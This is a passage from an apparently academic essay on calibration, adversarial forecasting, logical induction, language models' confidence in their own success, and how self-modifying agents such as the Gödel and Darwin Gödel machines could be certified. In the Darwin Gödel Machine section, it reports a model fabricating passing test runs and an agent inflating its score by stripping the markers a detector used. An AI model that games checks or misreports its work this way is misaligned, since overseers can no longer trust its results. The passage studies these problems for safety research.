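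*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes a simpler adversary, which Belot credits to Oakes and to a 1985 comment by Dawid. Someone with a snow machine reads each day's forecast and makes it snow if the stated probability of snow is below one half. Otherwise, it doesn't snow. Over an infinite sequence of days, there must be infinitely many days with snow, infinitely many without, or both. In any such infinite group, the forecasts are wrong by at least 50 percentage points on average.

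One of Dawid's examples of a Bayesian forecaster gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s snowy days out of n. Against the snow machine, it does as follows:

| Day | Snowy days so far | Forecast | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | no |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | yes |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | no |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | yes |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | no |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | yes |

It snows on half the days, always when the forecast is slightly below 50 percent and never when it is exactly 50. The forecasts approach 50 percent, so the record looks excellent to anyone who groups all forecasts near 50 percent. Majumdar's axiom covers every range of confidence, so an agent with a record like this would violate it.

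The same argument works against any deterministic forecaster, including an AI agent. A saboteur with a copy of a robot's software could find out how confident the robot will be of getting through a door, then lock the door if its confidence is 50 percent or more and leave it open otherwise. In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about calibrated answers, the saboteur is a program.

### Forecasting at random

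A forecaster can defeat this adversary by making some choices at random. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that such a forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies, whatever sequence of events occurs. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and record, but must decide whether to make snow before seeing that day's random choice.

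One method uses only whole percentages and keeps a running error for each, which is the number of snowy days that followed that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If five snowy days followed ten forecasts of 30 percent, the running error for 30 percent is 5 − 3 = 2. The error for 0 percent can't be negative, and the error for 100 percent can't be positive. So if no error is zero, there must be two neighbouring percentages, such as 49 and 50, where the lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high.

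The forecaster uses a percentage whose running error is zero if there is one. Otherwise, it picks at random between two neighbouring percentages whose errors have opposite signs, favouring the one with the smaller error. Suppose the running errors are +3 for 49 percent and −1 for 50 percent. The forecaster picks 49 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/4. On average, the sum of the squared errors then rises by about 0.27 if it snows and 0.26 if it doesn't, so the adversary gains almost nothing by choosing the weather. If the adversary knew that the forecast would be 49 percent, it could raise the sum by 3.3 by making it snow.

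This explains why the snow machine did so much damage to the Bayesian's calibration. The Bayesian's forecasts stayed close to one half, and the adversary exploited knowing which ones would fall just below it. If the forecaster chooses randomly between neighbouring values, the adversary can no longer know this, and the forecasts hardly change.

Forecasters still need many forecasts to become well calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the lowest calibration error they can guarantee with randomisation alone is generally proportional to 1/√n after n forecasts. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

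Unlike a claim about average performance, Foster and Vohra's guarantee needs no task distribution, and it holds even if the mix of tasks keeps changing. But somebody has to grade each task before the next forecast, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence rather than the next task. Suppose an agent is perfectly calibrated on 10,000 tasks, then states 90 percent confidence on each of 100 tasks of a new kind and fails them all. Over the whole sequence, its average confidence exceeds its success rate by less than one percentage point.

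A forecaster can also become calibrated this way without knowing anything about snow. The method uses only past forecasts and results, so an agent that failed every task could use it to learn to state a 0 percent chance of success.

### Whether certainty is a defect

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. His main examples concern learning the truth, and he extends the argument to calibration.

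Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. No finite amount of data can settle this, because any finite string could continue either way. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further digits would raise its probability for "periodic" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. An adversary can therefore choose digits that move the probability back and forth across this threshold forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer.

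An agent that isn't open-minded permanently settles on an answer after some strings of data, and is then wrong about some of the ways they could continue. So every Bayesian agent fails on some sequences, yet it gives those sequences a total probability of zero. Belot considers someone who tries to choose better initial beliefs. The new beliefs may succeed on every sequence where the old ones failed, but they will fail on infinitely many others. The person may reasonably suspect that the new beliefs will fail too, but no set of Bayesian beliefs allows that suspicion.

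Belot also proves that every forecaster is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences. The term comes from topology and can be defined with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of days, of any length, to a weather record. A property is typical if the second player can always force the record to have it. To force miscalibration, the second player responds to each block by running the snow machine long enough to create an average error of at least 0.25, either among forecasts below one half or among the others. The second player can do this on every turn, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated.

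I don't think this use of "typical" adds much to the argument. The second player could also add snowy days until the share of snowy days exceeded 99 percent, and then dry days until it fell below 1 percent. Typical weather therefore swings between these extremes forever, which a sequence of fair coin tosses has no chance of doing. But Belot's main complaint is that the agent has to give a probability of zero to a failure it knows is possible, and that complaint doesn't depend on the word "typical".

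Adam Elga replied in 2016 that this complaint depends on countable additivity, an assumption that Bayesians can drop. Under this assumption, the probability that one of an infinite list of separate possibilities is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a 50 percent chance that a snow machine will run every day forever, and a 50 percent chance that it will stop for good after some unknown day. If countable additivity holds, the probabilities of all the possible stopping days add up to one half, so very little is left for the remote ones. Each further day of snow then makes "forever" more likely. For example, if half of the remaining stopping probability falls on each successive day, ten days of snow raise the probability of "forever" from 50 to 99.9 percent.

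Without countable additivity, each particular stopping day can have probability zero even though the machine has a 50 percent chance of stopping eventually. No finite run of snowy days then counts as evidence that the machine will run forever, because the agent never expected it to stop so early. If the machine does run forever, the agent's probability that it will do so stays at 50 percent instead of approaching 100 percent. The agent can foresee this, so it gives itself a 50 percent chance of failing to approach the truth.

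Elga's reply shows that a Bayesian can be modest, but with a consequence that seems hard to accept. If the agent learned that the machine would eventually stop, then for any number of days we named, even a million, it would be certain that the machine would take longer than that to stop. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, thinks Belot has a good argument against Bayesians who give everything one precise probability, but that it does not extend neatly to those who allow imprecise probabilities, such as "between 20 and 60 percent".

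Whoever is right, an agent can't use this kind of certainty to verify itself. Every coherent forecaster whose probabilities are countably additive is certain of being calibrated, including the one who expects rain on odd-numbered days, so the certainty is no evidence that the forecasts are good.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

A sentence can play the same role as the snow machine. Gödel's method of self-reference lets us write a sentence that means "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". The sentence is true if the agent gives it 40 percent and false if the agent gives it 60 percent. An agent with exact knowledge of its own probabilities contradicts itself. If it gave the sentence 40 percent, it would know that it had, so it would be certain the sentence was true and should give it 100 percent.

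Paul Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem with a probability function that describes itself only approximately. Whenever the function gives a sentence a probability strictly between two limits, it must also be certain that the probability lies between them. Giving the sentence above a probability of 40 or 60 percent still leads to a contradiction, but giving it exactly 50 percent doesn't. The function is then certain that the probability lies between 49.9 and 50.1 percent, and between any closer limits on either side of 50, but it can remain uncertain whether the probability is below 50. Reflective oracles use a similar device when they answer borderline questions at random.

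*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and keeps revising them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea as a stock market in which each statement has a share worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The program is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

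For each day n, we can write a sentence that means "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the prices stayed at 40 cents, all the sentences would be true, and a trader could make 60 cents on every share. If the prices stayed at 60 cents, all the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The prices therefore have to approach 50 cents. The theory requires a trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so no trader can profit from whether a price is a tiny fraction of a cent above or below 50.

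A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80 percent, it already gives the statement about 80 percent or more. Otherwise, a trader in the market could profit by, for example, buying a share for 60 cents today when it would almost certainly sell for 80 cents next month.

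A logical inductor treats its own later confidence as good evidence but not as proof, so it doesn't have the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

This self-trust is a long-run property, with no useful bound on how long it takes to emerge. The definition rules out only unlimited profits, so traders may make large profits before the prices become sensible. We could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The known algorithm is also far too slow for real problems.

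No program can work out in general when the prices will become reliable. Suppose a program could name, for every statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves or refutes, a day on which its price is on the correct side of 50 cents. We could then write a program D that finds this day for the statement "D outputs 1" and looks up the price on that day. D outputs 0 if the price is above 50 cents and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so PA proves or refutes the statement, but the price on the named day is not on the correct side.

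### How well language models predict their success

Experienced weather forecasters, who soon learn whether each forecast was right, are well calibrated on the whole, according to a 1977 study that Dawid cites. Language models generally overestimate how often they will succeed.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at given tasks, and asked again during multi-step tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models did improve. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through the multi-step tasks.

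The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, which led to poor decisions. Suppose a job pays $100 for success and costs $100 for failure. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70 percent accepts the job, for an expected gain of $40. If its real chance is 40 percent, it loses $20 on average. When Barkan and colleagues let the models experience failures first, some became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others did not.

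An agent can misjudge its own work even after finishing it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that had completed their attempts overestimated their success rate by up to 55 percentage points, the gap for a Gemini model that predicted 77 percent success but achieved 22 percent. Asking agents to look for bugs in the finished work tended to give the best calibration, but the agents remained overconfident.

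*Blind Spots* (2026) examines predictions that models made from a task's description alone, before taking any action. The tasks came from two benchmarks of work at a computer's command line, of which TB2.1 is harder than TBLITE. The figures show by how many percentage points the average prediction exceeded the actual success rate:

| Model | TBLITE | TB2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
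| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. Subtracting the gap measured on TBLITE from each model's predictions on TB2.1 would have left an average error of only 2 or 3 points. This is encouraging, but both benchmarks contain the same general kind of work. They are better evidence about harder tasks than about unfamiliar ones, where a correction learned from old tasks might fail badly.

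Subtracting a constant from an agent's stated confidence also can't show which tasks it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores. In one run on 64 tasks, with randomness in its answers switched off, the model stated 50 percent at the start of every task, much like the agent that always states 50 percent. Its usual success rate was about 20 percent. Subtracting 30 points would make it roughly calibrated, but its confidence would still be the same for every task, and so useless for deciding which chores to give it.

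The model's confidence seemed more informative when the researchers included statements from later in each attempt. When they compared a statement from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt, the one from the success expressed higher confidence about 78 percent of the time, counting ties as half. But successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length, so a formula that uses only the number of steps taken so far can do as well as a real signal on this measure. At the first step, the formula scores exactly 50 percent, the same as guessing, so predictions made at that point are a fairer test of whether an agent can foresee its own failures.

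When an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, its users can correct the numbers. Foster and Hart prove that such corrections can remove miscalibration without losing the expertise in the original forecasts. For example, if an agent has succeeded at 60 percent of the tasks on which it stated 90 percent confidence, its users can read the next 90 as 60. They need a record of the agent's past successes and failures, so the method doesn't help with tasks where nobody can tell whether the agent succeeded.

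## Certifying a modified successor

If an agent rewrites its own code, the new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others, so its users need a new reason to trust it beyond the old version's record of successes and failures. This problem recurs at every step of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an agent makes a better one.

Majumdar calls such schemes "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent verifying that it, or its successor, is an AGI. He bases this on his Theorem 7.1, which at most rules out a certifier that is right about every possible agent. A self-improving agent doesn't need such a certifier, because it can reject every successor it can't verify, including some good ones.

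An agent can require proof that a change is an improvement, rely on tests, or adopt changes without any check. Without a check, small risks add up. If each change has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking something important, the chance that nothing important has broken after 100 changes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

### Rewriting after a proof

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the environments it might be in, and a utility function, which scores outcomes and includes the cost of computing time. The machine then follows these steps:

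1. The proof searcher tries out small programs that write proofs.
2. One of these programs proposes a rewrite, which may change any of the software, including the proof searcher.
3. The program looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite at a stated time has a higher expected utility than carrying on as before.
4. If it finds a proof before that time, the machine makes the switch.

Schmidhuber proves that any such switch is "globally optimal". Carrying on as before includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof already accounts for what the machine might find later. Suppose today's rewrite would bring a total reward of 120, while waiting would lead to a better rewrite tomorrow and a total of 150. Switching today is then worse, so a machine with true axioms can't prove that switching is better. But the proof compares the rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to find.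 If the searcher would never find anything good, a poor rewrite can count as globally optimal.

The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. If one axiom falsely states that pressing a certain lever always produces a reward, the machine may prove that it should keep pressing the lever for as long as it runs.

Undecidability is less of a problem for this design. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss improvements it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it will never prove any useful. But he points out that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life encounters only finitely many events. The machine also doesn't have to calculate exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

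Finding the proof may take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to a probability assigned to each in advance. If the right program has probability P and needs f steps, the search takes at most around f/P steps. With a choice of 10 instructions at each position, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even if it needs only 1,000 steps, the search could take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after proving that the switch was worthwhile.

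### Trusting a successor's proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more basic obstacle in 2013. Suppose a robot takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, using Peano arithmetic (PA) and some axioms about the world. It could build a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster. The robot can't foresee everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general argument:

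- The successor will act only if its theory proves the action safe.
- Whatever that theory proves is true.
- The successor's actions will therefore be safe.

The robot uses the same theory, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove the second statement. *Tiling Agents* calls this the "Löbian obstacle". An agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same.

A robot with a stronger theory can approve a successor with a weaker one. Let T₁ be the robot's original theory plus the assumption that whatever the original theory proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 rewrites, the latest robot uses the original theory and can't approve a successor that uses the same theory. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this, and each successor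 can prove less than the one before.

An agent that acts only on proofs from the first thousand axioms of PA can use the rest of PA to show that those proofs are sound. But approving a successor is also an action, so if the successor may use all of PA to approve its own successors, the first agent has to trust all of PA again.

Even an endless chain of theories, each able to prove that the next is trustworthy, would run into the procrastination paradox. Suppose a robot's goal is that someone eventually waters a plant, and it can either water the plant now or leave the job to its successor. It can prove that the successor will do only what leads to a watered plant, so it leaves the job. Every later robot reasons the same way, so nobody ever waters the plant, and each robot has proved something false.

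The ways around the obstacle all have drawbacks. A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs without a proof that they are right, but it may take impractically long to develop this trust. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" that stays the same while the rest of the system becomes more powerful. For the robot, this could be a permanent proof checker that must approve every action. No version of the robot could then improve the checker or adopt stronger axioms, and the designers would have to assume that the checker's axioms are true.

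A machine can justify some rewrites without assuming that its successor's proofs will be correct. For example, it can prove that a faster program gives the same outputs as its current one without establishing whether those outputs are right. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine is in a long, unrewarded set-up phase, although it could earn the highest possible reward by pressing a lever. A successor that only presses the lever never proves anything, so switching to it doesn't depend on later proofs being correct.

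Schmidhuber correctly observes that when a machine proves a rewrite worthwhile, the proof also covers all later rewrites that this one affects. But the Löbian obstacle may prevent the machine from finding such a proof when the benefit depends on what its successor will prove.

### Rewriting after a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace proofs with tests because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, an extra tool may help an agent built around one language model but confuse an agent built around another. Their system improves the code that gives a coding agent its tools and working methods, while the language model inside stays the same. Each round has three steps:

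1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has a chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The best agent on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark descended from two such agents, so a rule that rejected every agent scoring below its parent would have blocked its lineage.

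After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 percent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When only the original agent, and not its descendants, made the changes, the gains soon tapered off.

The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents. If 80 agents each had an independent 30 percent chance of solving each task, the best score on 50 tasks would typically be about 46 percent.

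The improvements also carried over to other models and tasks. These are results for the agent that the system developed on SWE-bench Verified with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test | Original agent | Developed agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 percent for the original.

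Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These faults cast more doubt on the scores than on the gain from 20 to 50 percent, because the original and final agents used the same model. But the system may have favoured agents whose behaviour suited the faulty tests.

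Agents can also learn to satisfy a check without doing what it is supposed to measure. The model sometimes wrote out a made-up test run with passing results when its input became very long. Zhang and colleagues used their system to reduce these false reports, and it found some real solutions. But one agent improved its score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that selects parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. If a system could edit its own tests, passing them would mean very little. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can't be rewritten and can evaluate and halt the rest.

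Even a test that is run honestly may measure the wrong thing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report a mismatch between agents' scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement. They therefore use a measure based on an agent's "clade", meaning the agent and its descendants. This measure is closer to the Gödel machine's criterion, which counts the later effects of a rewrite, but it estimates those effects from results instead of proving them.

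### Limiting the chance of a bad successor

The more candidates a system tests, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass. If 100 candidates each fail 5 percent of tasks, the chance that at least one passes 59 new tasks in a row is about 99 percent.

Testers can prevent this by making the test stricter for each new candidate. Suppose they accept a total risk of 5 percent of ever passing a candidate whose failure rate is 5 percent or more. They allow the first candidate 1/2 of that risk, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and the nth 1/(n(n + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 1, so the total risk is at most 5 percent however many candidates there are.

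| Candidate | Tasks it must pass without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1st | 72 |
| 10th | 151 |
| 100th | 239 |
| 1,000th | 328 |

So the series of rewrites can go on forever, unlike the chain of ever weaker theories. The guarantee requires new, independently drawn tasks for each candidate, and a test that the agent can't influence. It doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because that system reuses its tasks.

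### Properties that survive a rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can certify a lasting property of a system that keeps changing. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, if the rule can destroy a given property, such as safety, no program can determine for every version whether it and its successor both have the property or both lack it. He infers that even if we know the present version is safe, no program can determine whether the next one will be, unless the system has stopped changing.

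His own example contradicts this inference. The property is that a program halts on every input, and the rule keeps the program's output on input 0 but makes the program run forever on all other inputs. The next version therefore never has the property, so if we know that the present version has it, we know that the rewrite will destroy it. The original question is undecidable only because we may not know whether the present version has the property.

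A different rule does support his claim. Suppose the next version, before answering anything, searches for an input to which the present version answers "yes". If the present version answers every input, the next one does so only if the search succeeds. No program can determine, for every present version, whether the search will succeed, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. But, as with Majumdar's theorem, this rules out only a program that is right in every case, so a system could still refuse any rewrite it can't verify.

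A system can also keep changing and still be certifiable. Suppose a calculator stores one new product every day, always using a multiplication procedure that someone has proved correct. A single proof shows that no version of the calculator will ever give a wrong product. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply when a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, although he says this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

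He concludes that only narrow systems can be certified to remain safe, but this conclusion depends heavily on his definition of generality, which includes unrestricted self-modification. Majumdar's axioms require an agent to learn, but not to make unrestricted changes to its own code.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that repeated testing can't help. In his example, the tester asks questions 0 to 10 at stage 10, questions 0 to 11 at stage 11, and so on. Each version answers only the questions in its test correctly, so the system passes every test. The example works only because the system can predict the questions. If the tester drew them at random after each rewrite, a system that was wrong about most questions would soon fail.

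Certification takes time, and a new version that starts work before the check is finished acts without a certificate. The system can avoid this by pausing after each rewrite until the check is finished. Pausing is harder for an agent like Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as changing its own tools while it works.

### Chains of supervisors

A second AI system could check each new version of the first, a third could check the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain, however long, can provide an unconditional guarantee, because no program can decide whether the supervisor at the top will remain reliable. But his proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in ways that can destroy its reliability, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor whose code never changes.

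He argues that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it checks, because a weaker one sees only part of the system's behaviour. But a supervisor can check proofs instead of watching behaviour. A short, fixed program can check a proof about a much more capable system, which can do the harder work of finding the proof. This method works only for successors that come with proofs, and it still relies on the axioms being true.

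The checker may also contain bugs, and any program used to verify it may have bugs too. Yampolskiy describes this as a regress of verifiers. He thinks more checking can increase our confidence but never make us certain. If two checkers each miss 1 percent of faulty proofs, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same faulty proof once in 10,000 on average. Checkers that share code or a design are more likely to miss the same faulty proofs.
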